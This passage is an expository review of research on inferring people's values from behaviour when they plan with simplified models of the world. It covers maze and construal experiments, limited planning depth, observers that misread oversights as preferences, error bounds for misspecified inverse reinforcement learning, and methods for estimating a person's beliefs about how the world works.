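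The first experiment with the falling ball had 220 participants. Value-guided construal explained almost nothing about what they remembered after controlling for the just-in-time model's predictions (a partial correlation of 0.08). The just-in-time model's partial correlation, controlling for value-guided construal, was 0.49. The second experiment, with 50 participants, used the settings fitted in the first. Some of its scenes had an obstacle that the ball would hit only about half the time, but hitting it would change where the ball landed. People remembered these obstacles moderately well, but less well than obstacles that the ball was sure to hit and that made no difference to where it landed.

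Another experiment tested whether people just remember scenes that look a certain way. It used pairs of almost identical scenes containing a teleporter, which moves the ball from an entrance to an exit. Swapping the entrance and exit changed which obstacles the ball would hit. People remembered an obstacle better than chance only if the ball hit it in their version of the scene.

The fits to the maze data call for some caution. Chen and colleagues chose the planner's settings separately for each measure to maximize the correlation. In six of the nine cases, the best settings made the planner favor squares farther from the goal. That is a strange way to look for a route, so the settings probably don't literally describe how people search.

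Chen and colleagues also tested whether adding details during planning saves effort. They generated 40 random mazes and scored several ways of planning by the length of the resulting route, with penalties for every square explored and every obstacle kept in mind. The just-in-time model scored best for most combinations of the two penalties. Value-guided construal scored best only when there was no penalty for exploring squares and a low penalty for keeping obstacles in mind. Planning with every obstacle scored best when the penalty for exploring was high and the penalty for memory was low.

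The just-in-time model also included fewer obstacles on average than value-guided construal. In one maze, the best construal contained every obstacle, while the just-in-time model used about half of them. Value-guided construal needs more because it scores a plan as if the person could never revise it, so it has to include any obstacle where the plan might get stuck. But this comparison used a planner that prefers squares close to the goal, unlike most of the versions that best fit people's behavior, so it shows that this kind of model can be efficient without showing that people are.

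In all these tasks, the scene stayed still and in view, and people knew from the start which object to follow and where it was going. Chen and colleagues expect people in familiar places to rely partly on landmarks they already know to be useful, and suggest combining the two models for such cases.

### How layout affects what people notice

People can also include an obstacle in their construal because of what is next to it. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues predicted each person's awareness of one obstacle from their awareness of the other six in the same maze, ranked by distance. In data from the first maze experiment, awareness of an obstacle was 0.26 points higher for each extra point of awareness of the nearest obstacle, and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of awareness of the second nearest. For the two farthest obstacles, the relationship was negative (−0.13 each). The pattern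 remained after controlling for each obstacle's relevance according to value-guided construal, and it recurred in the second maze experiment and in a new laboratory study.

Some of this could come from people's routes, since a route that passes one obstacle often passes its neighbors. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues explain it as a spotlight of attention that lights up a whole area. They adjusted the predictions of value-guided construal to allow for this:

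P′(i) = ½ · [P(i) + average of P over the neighbors of i]

P(i) is the original probability that obstacle i is in the construal, and the neighbors of i are the obstacles within three squares of it. For example, an irrelevant obstacle with a probability of 0.1 rises to 0.5 if its neighbors are all at 0.9, and a relevant obstacle at 0.9 falls to 0.5 if its neighbors are all at 0.1.

The adjusted model predicted people's awareness better in all three datasets. In the laboratory study, however, the improvement came entirely from mazes whose relevant obstacles were spread over both the left and right sides. When most were on one side, the original model did slightly better, and people's awareness matched relevance more closely. Having most of them at the top or at the bottom had no consistent effect. In three of the one-sided mazes, people on average paid attention to the wrong side.

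People also differed in stable ways. Some concentrated on one side of a maze whether or not the relevant obstacles were on that side, and those who did so in one-sided mazes also tended to do so in balanced ones (rank correlation 0.88). Fitting the spotlight's width to each person in one set of mazes greatly improved predictions for the other set. But each person completed few trials, and for seven of the 35 participants the data did not yield a usable width.

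So two walkers who like café X equally may differ in whether they notice the passage. A walker who has to watch a busy crossing beside it is likely to notice it, but one who is watching for a bus across the street may miss it.

### Keeping an old simplification

The just-in-time model doesn't easily explain how a walker could overlook the passage. In this model, people treat everything as open until they find something in the way, so a walker who wanted to go to X would start by imagining a straight line through the buildings. The model explains why people miss a wall better than it explains why they treat an opening as a wall.

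The experiments with notched blocks in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* suggest that people miss openings because they keep an old simplification when changing it takes effort. In the essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ho compares this effort to switching between languages.

The effort of switching models can change the choice in the earlier example of passage B. A person with a penalty of 0.5 per detail should include the passage, because doing so raises the value from −12.5 to −12. Now suppose this person has always treated the wall as solid, and changing that model carries a one-time penalty of 2. Including the passage today then has a value of −14, which is below −12.5, so the person takes the detour again.

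The person would break even on the change after four trips and be ahead by 3 after ten. But someone who considers only today's trip will never make the change. Someone else who learned the route when the passage was more useful already has it in mind and keeps using it. The two want the same things and face the same street, but only one uses the passage.

According to the figures in Ho's lecture, the effect of the training mazes in the study with 377 adults was about eleven times its standard error. The evidence that the effect faded during the test was much weaker, with an estimate about twice its standard error.

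### Planning only a few steps ahead

People can also make mistakes with a complete model of the world, because they can't think through everything that might happen. With four directions to choose from at each step, there are over a million possible sequences of ten steps. People may cope by looking only a few steps ahead, or by pruning, which means abandoning a line of thought as soon as it looks bad.

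A walker may know all about the passage but think only two steps ahead. The door of Y is two steps away and the door of X is three, so the walker's plans include the reward at Y but not the one at X. This walker goes to Y every day, like someone who has overlooked the passage. But a sign at the passage would make no difference to this walker, while moving the door of X one step closer would. A walker who prunes may reject the passage because it is dark, without ever considering what lies beyond it.

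Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, studied how far ahead people plan. Players of a phone game had 60 seconds to draw a path through a grid that collected every gem without visiting any point twice. Some of the 90 problems could be solved by always going to the nearest gem. Others required players to plan ahead to avoid a dead end, and the hardest required planning up to eight gems ahead. The analysis covered the 65 players who attempted at least 80 problems.

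Eluchans and colleagues compared the number of gems that players collected before first turning back with the results of eight computer planners, which planned from one to eight gems ahead. In each group of problems, the planner that most often matched the players best was the one with the minimum depth needed to solve them. Part of this result was to be expected, because many players solved the problems and a shallower planner cannot. The more informative part is that players resembled the planner with just enough depth more often than any deeper one. Eluchans and colleagues leave open how people work out the right depth. People might judge it from a first glance at the grid, or start with a short plan and extend it until it works.

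Players' choices also looked more random on problems that required deeper planning, so a noisy-rational model with a single β would not fit all the problems. A planner that occasionally made a completely random move fitted better than the softmax rule on every problem.

Players also tended to choose points with many well-connected neighbors, even if this made the path longer. The shortest path was the worst of seven predictors of which points they would pass through, worse even than random choice. Eluchans and colleagues suggest that players were keeping their options open and avoiding dead ends. An observer who assumed that people take the shortest path to what they want might conclude that these players liked the places they passed on the way.

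### Planning less when the world is unpredictable

In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026) gave 300 people a tree of treasure chests, each labeled with a number of points from 1 to 9. Participants moved down the tree, going left or right at each step, and tried to collect as many points as possible. For one group of 100, some chests gave a random number of points regardless of their label. For another, the chests farther down could change after each step. For the third, the game sometimes reversed the participant's choice of left or right. Participants always knew how likely these events were.

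All three groups spent less time on their first choice as the game became less predictable. Based on the fitted trends, this time fell between the most and least predictable versions by about 47% with unreliable labels, 39% with changing chests and 37% with reversed choices. Thinking time is a reasonable measure of planning effort, and *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* supports this with evidence from chess.

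Of the models Lei and colleagues fitted to people's choices, the best assumed that people look a limited number of rows ahead and treat the tree as perfectly predictable. In these models, people follow their estimates of value less closely when the tree is less predictable, so the fitted β fell by a factor of roughly six or seven between the most and least predictable versions.

But a lower β is hard to distinguish from an accurate belief about the labels. If half the labels are meaningless, the expected difference between two paths is half the difference between their labels. Someone who understands this and has a β of 2 will make the same choices as someone with a β of 1 who takes every label at face value. The two differ only when all the labels are meaningless, because the first person should then ignore them. Participants still leaned toward higher labels in that condition, which is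 evidence that they took labels partly at face value.

An observer who measures β in one setting and uses it in another may therefore draw wrong conclusions. The walker may pick a café carelessly in a town where places keep closing only because careful planning isn't worthwhile there. The same walker might choose very consistently at home.

### What an omission says about values

Habit and layout change how much an observer can learn from a visit to Y. In the earlier calculation, Y was worth 6, keeping the passage in mind carried a penalty of 1, and α was 1. The table below compares the hypothesis that the walker prefers Y with three hypotheses in which the walker prefers X, and shows how strongly one visit to Y favors the first. In the second row, the walker is used to treating the buildings as solid, and changing that picture carries a penalty of 5. In the third, the layout of the street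 gives every walker a 20% chance of noticing the passage, regardless of preference.

| What decides whether the passage is in mind | X worth 7 | X worth 10 | X worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of representation alone | 1.5 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 6,100 to 1 |
| Value of representation and an old habit | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 42 to 1 |
| Layout alone | 1.25 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 |

If the observer uses the first row for a walker with the old habit, the evidence against a strong liking for X will look almost 150 times as strong as it is. The visit will also look like evidence against a moderate liking, although it is almost no evidence either way.

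In the just-in-time model, what people want affects what they notice only through their choice of destination. A walker who sets out for X imagines a route there and notices what is in the way, whether X is worth 10 or 20. What the walker has noticed is therefore a clue to where they were thinking of going, but not to how much they wanted to go there. The model doesn't cover the choice between two cafés, because every maze had a single goal.

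People may still notice more when more is at stake, as the reward-guided prior assumes. In the gem game, red gems doubled the points, but planning depth followed the same pattern for red gems as for blue ones. This is only weak evidence against the assumption, because players who were already looking far enough ahead to solve a problem had no reason to look further, and planning depth is not the same as the amount of detail in a person's model.

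Observers can sometimes see where people look as well as the route they take. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* estimates how far ahead people plan by comparing the shortest routes through one, two, three or four goals with where people look before they move. If the walker looks down the passage and then carries on to Y, the observer has better reason to think the walker prefers Y. But a walker who never looks at the passage may still have noticed it. Participants in da Silva Castanheira and colleagues' laboratory study were aware of obstacles that they mostly hadn't looked at directly.

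## Whether treating simplification as noise distorts the inferred values

An observer who treats every mistake as a random slip will sometimes read an oversight as a preference. Rane and colleagues used mazes that work like the café example to test how wrong this observer's inferences can be, and whether an observer who allows for oversights does better.

### A reversed preference

The mazes contain three-by-three blocks of squares that stand for buildings. People can't walk through a block's dark squares, but some blocks have lighter squares, called notches, that people can walk through. Each of the three mazes has a pink goal and a yellow goal. In one maze, people can reach both goals without using a notch. In the other two, blocks enclose the pink goal, so people can reach it only through a notch.

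Rane and colleagues simulated four demonstrators, one for each combination of preference (pink or yellow) and way of seeing the maze (noticing the notches or treating every block as solid). Two observers then watched each demonstrator go through all three mazes. The reward-only observer assumed that the demonstrator knew the true dynamics, while the joint observer inferred the reward and the construal together.

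The two observers did about equally well when the demonstrator noticed the notches. The hard case was the demonstrator who preferred pink but overlooked the notches, going to pink in the open maze and to yellow in the other two. The reward-only observer confidently concluded that this demonstrator preferred yellow, while the joint observer correctly inferred a preference for pink.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that demonstrators who think both goals are reachable choose their preferred one nine times in ten, and that distance doesn't matter. The table gives the probability of one visit to pink in the open maze and two visits to yellow in the enclosed ones.

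| Demonstrator | Open maze | Two enclosed mazes | Probability of all three visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices notches | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Prefers yellow, notices notches | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Prefers pink, overlooks notches | 0.9 | 1 × 1 | 0.9 |
| Prefers yellow, overlooks notches | 0.1 | 1 × 1 | 0.1 |

The reward-only observer considers only the first two rows and favors yellow by 9 to 1. A joint observer who starts with equal odds on all four rows favors pink by about 5 to 1. More data would widen the disagreement. After ten enclosed mazes instead of two, the reward-only observer would favor yellow by almost 400 million to 1, and the joint observer would favor pink by nearly 7 to 1.

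The joint observer succeeds because of the open maze, where overlooking the notches makes no difference. From the two enclosed mazes alone, the same calculation would favor yellow by 1.8 to 1. So allowing for oversights prevents false confidence, but the observer also needs to see the person make a choice that the oversight doesn't affect.

### How people judged the same paths

Rane and colleagues also showed 100 people replays of the twelve paths. For each demonstrator, participants answered two true-or-false questions about whether the person realized that they could walk through notches and whether the person preferred the pink goal.

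| Demonstrator | Participants who identified the preference correctly |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices notches | 99% |
| Prefers yellow, notices notches | 98% |
| Prefers yellow, overlooks notches | 98% |
| Prefers pink, overlooks notches | 70% |

In the hard case, most people agreed with the joint observer. Participants' judgments about preferences had a correlation of 0.970 with the joint observer's and 0.757 with the reward-only observer's. The percentages are better evidence, because each correlation is based on just four scenarios and the difference between them comes mainly from the hard case. When the demonstrator overlooked the notches, 70% of participants answered "pink" if the demonstrator preferred pink, and only 2% did if the demonstrator preferred yellow. A reward-only observer would have answered "yellow" for both.

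The instructions made the task easier than working out what a stranger on the street wants. Participants read that notches are hard to see, that the pink goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't paying attention to them, and that people always pick their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. On that last assumption, a single visit to pink in the open maze is enough to show which goal someone prefers, yet 30% of participants got it wrong. The experiment shows that most people can take an oversight into account once they are told it is possible, but it doesn't show how often they think of it themselves.

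The researchers also helped the joint observer by specifying which feature a demonstrator might overlook. In the 2024 version of the paper, they acknowledge that real settings have countless more features and that a hard-coded model like theirs would not be enough there.

The demonstrators were all simulated, although earlier experiments found that real people also overlook notches. What the simulated demonstrators overlooked didn't depend on what they wanted, whereas in value-guided construal it would.

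### What an upper bound can show

Rane and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that ignoring construals is risky. They borrow a result from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), who studied observers and demonstrators in environments with different dynamics in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. For example, a self-driving car might learn from somebody driving a car that handles differently. The result limits how much value the observer can lose because of the difference:

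loss ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · d

R_max is the largest absolute reward. The distance d measures the largest disagreement between the two sets of dynamics. For each state and action, we add up the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each next state, and d is the largest of these sums. Each sum is at most 2, and equals 2 when no next state is possible under both dynamics.

Overlooking a single passage is enough to reach that maximum, because a step into the passage succeeds in the true dynamics but leaves the walker in place in the internal dynamics. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the bound is 0.9 × 1 / 0.01 × 2 = 180. But with rewards between −1 and 1, the value of any policy lies between −10 and 10, so the values of two policies can never differ by more than 20. The bound is informative only when d is below about 0.22, which means that the internal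 dynamics misplace no more than 11% of the probability for any action. This might hold for someone who slightly misjudges how often a door is locked, but not for someone who forgets that the door exists.

The formula gives only an upper bound on the loss. Rane and colleagues conclude from it that the risk grows rapidly with the discount factor, the rewards and the mismatch, but the loss can stay at zero while the bound rises. For example, a driver who forgets a parked car that isn't in the way has a d of 2 and still drives perfectly.

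Viano and colleagues give an example showing that large losses are possible. A demonstrator tries to reach a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step, but in the demonstrator's environment the road sometimes leads to a place that gives −1. The observer's own road is reliable, but the observer copies where the demonstrator ends up. The loss is γ / (1 − γ) · d, where d is the mismatch between the two environments. At a discount factor γ of 0.9, the loss is 18 if the demonstrator's road always leads to the bad place. Viano and colleagues call their bound tight because the loss in this example, like the bound, is proportional to the mismatch, but at that discount factor the loss is a tenth of the bound.

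The theorem also fits some omissions better than others. Viano and colleagues' demonstrator acts in a different environment, whereas someone planning on a construal acts in the true one. This makes no difference for the walker, who behaves like someone in a town where the passage is bricked up. But a person who forgets a wall walks into it and gets stuck, which would not happen in a town without the wall.

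Viano and colleagues propose a more cautious observer that learns a policy by assuming an opponent sometimes takes over and makes the worst possible move. In simulated grids, this observer did better than the standard one when the demonstrator's environment was much more random than the observer's, and sometimes slightly worse when the two environments were similar. Those experiments varied how often moves randomly went astray, so they don't show whether caution helps when the demonstrator has forgotten a passage.

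### How large the error could be in the café example

Suppose an observer knows that Y is worth 6 and assumes a β of 3. A walker goes to Y 99 times in 100 because they overlook the passage. Under the observer's model, this means that going to Y is better than going to X by log(99) / 3, or about 1.5. The observer therefore infers that going to X is worth 3.3 and that X itself is worth about 4.6, regardless of how much the walker would actually like X.

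| True worth of X | Error in the inferred worth | Value lost per trip if the observer recommends Y | Chance that the walker leaves out the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 68% |
| 10 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 19% |
| 20 | 15.4 | 9.7 | 0.02% |

The last column comes from the earlier example, in which keeping the passage in mind carried a penalty of 1 and α was 1. If the walker chooses a construal in this way, the most harmful errors are also very rare. Large errors become likely when the walker leaves out the passage for some other reason, such as a habit formed in another town or never having heard of it. So for an observer who treats simplification as noise, habit and ignorance pose a greater risk than the sensible simplification that the basic theory describes.

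### Mistakes that reveal more than perfect planning

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a person who makes mistakes often reveals at least as much about their values as one who plans perfectly, if the observer knows what kind of mistakes the person makes.

In one simulation, a short-sighted planner moves on a small grid of ice with a hole in it. A reward worth 4 is far away, and another worth either 0 or 1 is close. A perfect planner goes around the hole to the larger reward in both cases, so an observer can't tell whether the smaller one is worth anything. A planner who looks only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward only if it is worth 1, so an observer who knows about the short-sightedness can tell the two cases apart.

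An observer who doesn't know that a person is planning on a simplified model will misjudge what the person values. Suppose the person looks at most four steps ahead and goes to a near reward because the far one is beyond that range. An observer who models the person as noisily rational assumes that they considered both rewards, and infers that the far one can't be worth much more to them than the near one.

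Chan and colleagues measure how informative a way of planning is by the mutual information between the reward and the policy:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π)

H(R) is the observer's uncertainty about the reward before seeing any behavior, and H(R | π) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the whole policy. If the person would do the same thing whatever the reward was, the two are equal and the observer learns nothing about the reward from the behavior.

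Even random mistakes can reveal how much a person values an action. Suppose one action is worth a positive amount r and another is worth nothing. A perfect planner always takes the first, so an observer learns only that r is positive. A softmax planner takes the first with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β · r)), so an observer who knows β can work out r from how often the planner takes the second.

Chan and colleagues tested several biases in 20 randomly generated environments, with 64 candidate rewards in each. The biases included overconfidence about controlling random events, optimism and several forms of short-sightedness. An observer who knew about the bias and saw 30 steps of behavior sometimes inferred the reward better from a biased planner than from a perfect one. This happened at some strength of every bias except one that affects how people perceive gains and losses.

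Another simulation had drivers merging into traffic, with four candidate rewards that weighted speed differently. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so the observer learned about as much about their reward as from the answer to one yes-or-no question.

The advantage disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When an observer in the random environments assumed softmax noise with a β of 10, the inferences were sometimes worse than the prior, so the observer would have done better to ignore the behavior. Whether the observer had the right model mattered much more than which bias the person had.

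Simplification can be informative in the same way. A perfect planner goes to X whether it is worth 7, 10 or 20. A walker who forms a new construal every day goes to Y less often the more X is worth to them, as the table above shows, so the frequency of the mistake reveals how much they like X. The frequency doesn't reveal this for a newcomer who has never heard of the passage, because they go to Y every day.

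Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knew the type of a person's bias but was wrong about its strength often did better than one who assumed noise. An observer who assumed one form of short-sightedness when the person had another also did better than one who assumed noise. These results suggest that a rough model of what people overlook might be enough, but none of the simulated biases removed a wall or an opening from the person's model of the world.

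### When a better model guarantees a better inference

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether an observer with a nearly correct model of a person will infer a nearly correct reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model predicts the person's choices perfectly and grows as the model gives less probability to what the person does.

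Their first theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. It shows that for any set of observations and any model, there is a possible demonstrator whose behavior is as close to the model as we like, but whose true reward is far from the one the observer infers. The squared distance between the two rewards is more than half the largest possible.

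To prove this, Hong and colleagues construct a demonstrator who, only under one particular reward, strongly favors a very narrow band of actions around each action the observer happened to see. The bands are so narrow that they hardly change the demonstrator's overall behavior, but they contain all the observations, so they dominate the inference. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to have biases that match the observer's data so exactly.

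The walker's case is different because the observer's model is far from right. Suppose X is worth 10. An observer with a β of 3 expects the walker to go to Y less than once in a thousand walks, but the walker goes there every day. The KL divergence is about 7.3, compared with 0.7 if the observer gave Y even odds. Omitting one detail can change a person's model of the world only slightly but change their behavior greatly.

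The second theorem is more encouraging:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) · average KL divergence

The average is over the states that the person visits. The theorem requires the probabilities of actions to be strongly log-concave in the reward, both in the observer's model and in the person's real behavior. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward, always curves downward, and c is the minimum curvature. Roughly, once an action becomes less likely as a reward rises, it never becomes more likely again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, because going up is best when a reward is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

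The condition fails in a more basic way for a walker who has never heard of the passage. This walker goes to Y however much X is worth, so the curve is flat, c is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data best when the observer uses the correct model, and that isn't true here either. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover cases where an omission completely hides what the person wants. It is more relevant to a walker who becomes more likely to notice the passage as the value of X rises, because this walker's choices still depend on the reward.

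A corollary covers people with false internal dynamics. It bounds the KL divergence by 2 · A · R_max / (1 − γ)² · d, where A is the number of actions and d is the same distance that Viano and colleagues use. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an overlooked passage (d = 2), the bound is 1,600. The KL divergence can't exceed about 21 in that setting, so this bound is as uninformative for omitted details as the bound of 180.

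Hong and colleagues then tested whether the error in the reward grows steadily with the error in the model. In their simulated grids, the demonstrator can head for a distant goal past pools of lava or stop at a safer place that is worth less. Each move has a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction, which the demonstrator underestimates. The more they underestimate it, the more readily they head for the goal, so an observer who assumes they know the danger will misjudge how much they want to reach the goal. The error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the KL divergence.

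Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft sideways. The researchers also collected games from ten people, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough to the side. As the observer's model came closer to how these people played, the observer inferred the pad's position more accurately.

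These tests give good reason to expect that better models will usually lead to better inferences. But the demonstrators mostly misjudged how strong or how likely something was, and the observer had only one number to infer. A player who underestimates gravity still aims at the pad, so their behavior still depends on where it is. No test hid an option from the demonstrator completely, as happens when someone overlooks a passage.

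### An error in a single transition

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, leave log-concavity mostly unexamined and measure error by squared distance, which can be misleading. Doubling every reward can create an enormous distance without changing what the person wants. The distance is tiny if every reward is tiny and we reverse its sign, even though the person now wants the opposite.

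Their own measure compares how two rewards rank all possible policies. It first removes differences that don't affect the ranking, such as scale and potential shaping. A distance of 0 means the rankings are the same, 1 means they are reversed, and unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

By this measure, a wrong β does no harm if the person really is noisy-rational and the observer knows the whole policy, because a different β only rescales the reward. Ghosal and colleagues studied observers with limited data and found that a wrong β could do harm.

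An error about the dynamics is much more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the dynamics the person plans with, for a single action in a single state, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 away from the true one. This holds for perfect, softmax and maximum-entropy planners.

The proof relies on moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action. Suppose the passage has a gate, and two walkers both believe it is open nine times in ten. The observer assumes they believe it is open eight times in ten.

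| | First walker | Second walker |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for reaching the courtyard | 10 | 20 |
| Reward for finding the gate locked | 0 | −90 |
| Expected reward if the gate is open nine times in ten | 9 | 9 |
| Expected reward if it is open eight times in ten | 8 | −2 |

Both walkers expect 9 from entering the passage, so they behave identically and the observer infers the same reward for both. But by the observer's figures, entering is worth 8 to the first and −2 to the second, so the observer must be wrong about at least one of them. More extreme rewards could make the difference as large as we liked.

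The theorem covers omitted details, because leaving out a wall or a passage changes at least one transition. But it does not support treating omissions as noise. A joint observer who correctly guesses that the walker overlooked the passage but is slightly wrong about some other belief has no guarantee about the inferred values either.

It is also a worst-case result. Few people would mind a locked gate nine times as much as they would enjoy an ordinary café. An observer who assumed that rewards were moderate, or who saw the second walker risk a locked gate elsewhere, could rule out the −90. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the problem, as long as the true reward isn't excluded. They also suggest studying how likely large errors are instead of whether they are possible. Hong and colleagues' experiments come closer to measuring that likelihood,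 which is partly why the two papers reach such different conclusions.

Skalse and Abate's longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites work by Freedman and colleagues on observers who are wrong about which options a person was choosing from. This error is closer to the walker's case than an error about probabilities, and Freedman and colleagues found that its consequences can be catastrophic.

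### Recent work on imperfect demonstrators

Researchers have since shown that some kinds of error are fairly harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who slightly mistakes the goal of a task or acts more randomly than the observer assumes. It proves that with enough data, the inferred reward works about as well in new environments as the expert's own, as long as some reward close to the true one explains the expert's behavior.

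That condition separates mild oversights from serious ones. If X is worth 7 to the walker, a slightly different reward would make Y the better choice, because X would only have to be worth just under 6.7. If X is worth 20, no slightly different reward would explain why the walker goes to Y.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies a different problem, in which the learner can't reproduce the expert's behavior exactly, perhaps because a robot is less agile than the person it copies. The learner aims to perform well whatever the true reward is, so we can't learn from the results what the person wants.

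People can also discover something they had overlooked while the observer is still watching them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even models that allow for false beliefs or consistent mistakes have generally assumed that a person's policy stays the same over time. Suppose the walker goes to Y for ten days, discovers the passage and goes to X for the next five. An observer who assumes a fixed policy, and that people pick their favorite nine times in ten, counts five more visits to Y than to X and favors Y by about 59,000 to one. If the observer allows for the discovery, the last five visits are strong evidence that the walker prefers X, and the first ten provide very little evidence about the walker's preference.

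## Whether a person's simplified model can be recovered from their actions

In the experiments with notched mazes, the researchers told the joint observer which feature a demonstrator might overlook. On a real street, an observer would have to infer this from people's actions. One method lets a person's internal dynamics take almost any form. Another assumes that people's models only leave things out, and estimates which kinds of things they tend to miss.

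### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

The hotel guest who always pressed the left half of the heating switch might have liked warm rooms, or might have liked cool rooms and mixed up the two halves. Suppose a researcher pays this guest to keep the room cool for a day, and the guest still presses the left half. The researcher knows the guest's goal, so the presses show that the guest believes the left half cools the room. When the guest later presses it for their own comfort, the researcher can infer that they like cool rooms.

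Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, present an algorithm that estimates a person's internal model of how the world responds to their actions, using tasks with known rewards. It then uses that model to infer what the person wants in other tasks. They assume that the person's beliefs don't change along the way.

A machine usually learns dynamics from records of a state, an action and the state that followed. That doesn't work here, because the person may have expected a different next state from the one that occurred. Reddy and colleagues therefore use only the states and actions. Their algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, assumes that people follow the softmax rule with a β of 1. For each task i, it measures how far a set of action values Qᵢ is from what the person would get by planning with internal dynamics T̃:

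δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σₛ′ T̃(s′ | s, a) · [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ · Vᵢ(s′)]

Here Vᵢ is the soft value function from maximum-entropy IRL. The algorithm then looks for the action values and dynamics that minimize

− Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ / 2) · Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

The first sum covers the observed actions and is small when the action values make those actions likely. The second covers every task, state and action, and is small when the action values could have come from planning with T̃. The constant ρ sets the balance between the two sums. Each task has its own action values, but all the tasks share one T̃. A computer adjusts the action values and T̃ together in small steps, so it doesn't have to work out a complete plan for every T̃ it tries.

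In the hotel example, suppose the payment makes a cool hour worth 3 to the guest, and only the next hour matters. If the guest presses the left half 95% of the time, the softmax rule implies that pressing left is worth about 2.9 more to them than pressing right. The guest must therefore be about 99% sure that the left half cools the room. If a cool hour were worth 6, the same presses would imply that the guest is only about 75% sure. So the researcher needs to know how much the guest wants the payment as well as what it is for.

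### Why one task is not enough

Reddy and colleagues point out that if the only task is to reach the top left corner of a grid, the algorithm may infer internal dynamics in which every action leads straight to that corner. Under the softmax rule, a person with those beliefs would have no reason to prefer one action to another, so dynamics in which only the observed actions lead to the corner would fit even better. Neither set of dynamics would help the observer with any other task.

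One remedy is to observe the person in several tasks. Reddy and colleagues' grid has 49 squares, any of which can be the target, and four actions. If each action has a definite result, the actions available in a square can lead to at most four other squares, so a single T̃ can't let the person reach the target in one step in all 49 tasks. To explain the person's behavior, T̃ has to describe what they believe each action does.

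The other remedy is a prior that keeps the person's beliefs near reality:

T̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b T(s′ | s, b) · f(b | s, a)

T is the true dynamics, and f(b | s, a) is the probability that a person who takes action a would have taken action b if they had known T. Under this prior, a person can mistake one button for another but can't expect a button to move them across the grid. In the café example, a walker could not believe in a passage that doesn't exist, but could mistake the passage for a wall as long as some real action at its mouth, such as standing still, leaves them where they are.

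### Simulated people with scrambled controls

Reddy and colleagues tested both remedies on simulated people who had the four directions mixed up. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, the estimated dynamics became more accurate with more tasks. The algorithm did much better when people had the same mix-up everywhere than when it varied from square to square. The prior helped with the uniform mix-up but had inconsistent effects on the varying one.

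In another simulation, people used arrow keys to move a point that had inertia, but they believed it had none and that the keys set its speed directly. They overshot the target and swung back and forth around it. The algorithm correctly recovered all eight numbers that described their beliefs.

The most relevant simulation tested whether the estimated dynamics help an observer infer rewards. When a simulated person had the directions mixed up, a standard maximum-entropy observer, which assumed that the person knew the true dynamics, failed to learn the person's rewards. The same observer learned them accurately when it used the dynamics the algorithm had estimated from other tasks. An observer that estimated the rewards and the dynamics at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the one that learned the dynamics first.

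Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but that the right dynamics are then usually too hard to learn. They connect this difficulty to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behavior alone can't separate values from ignorance. Known rewards avoid the problem, but someone has to supply them. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), one reviewer asked how an observer would get a person to pursue a given reward in a real application.

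An observer could, for example, ask the walker to collect a parcel from café X. But this may change the beliefs the observer wanted to measure, because the walker learns from the request that X exists and now has a reason to look for the way in.

### Twelve people playing Lunar Lander

Reddy and colleagues also tested their method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander. The game had nine possible landing sites, so each player provided data on nine tasks with known rewards. The algorithm searched 100 randomly generated versions of the game's physics for those in which people's play made the most sense. The speed of the game mattered most. People played as if the game ran more slowly than it did, which would also have made forces such as gravity weaker.

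The researchers then used the estimated physics to help the players. When a player pressed a control, the computer worked out what the player expected to happen and took the action whose real effect came closest. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

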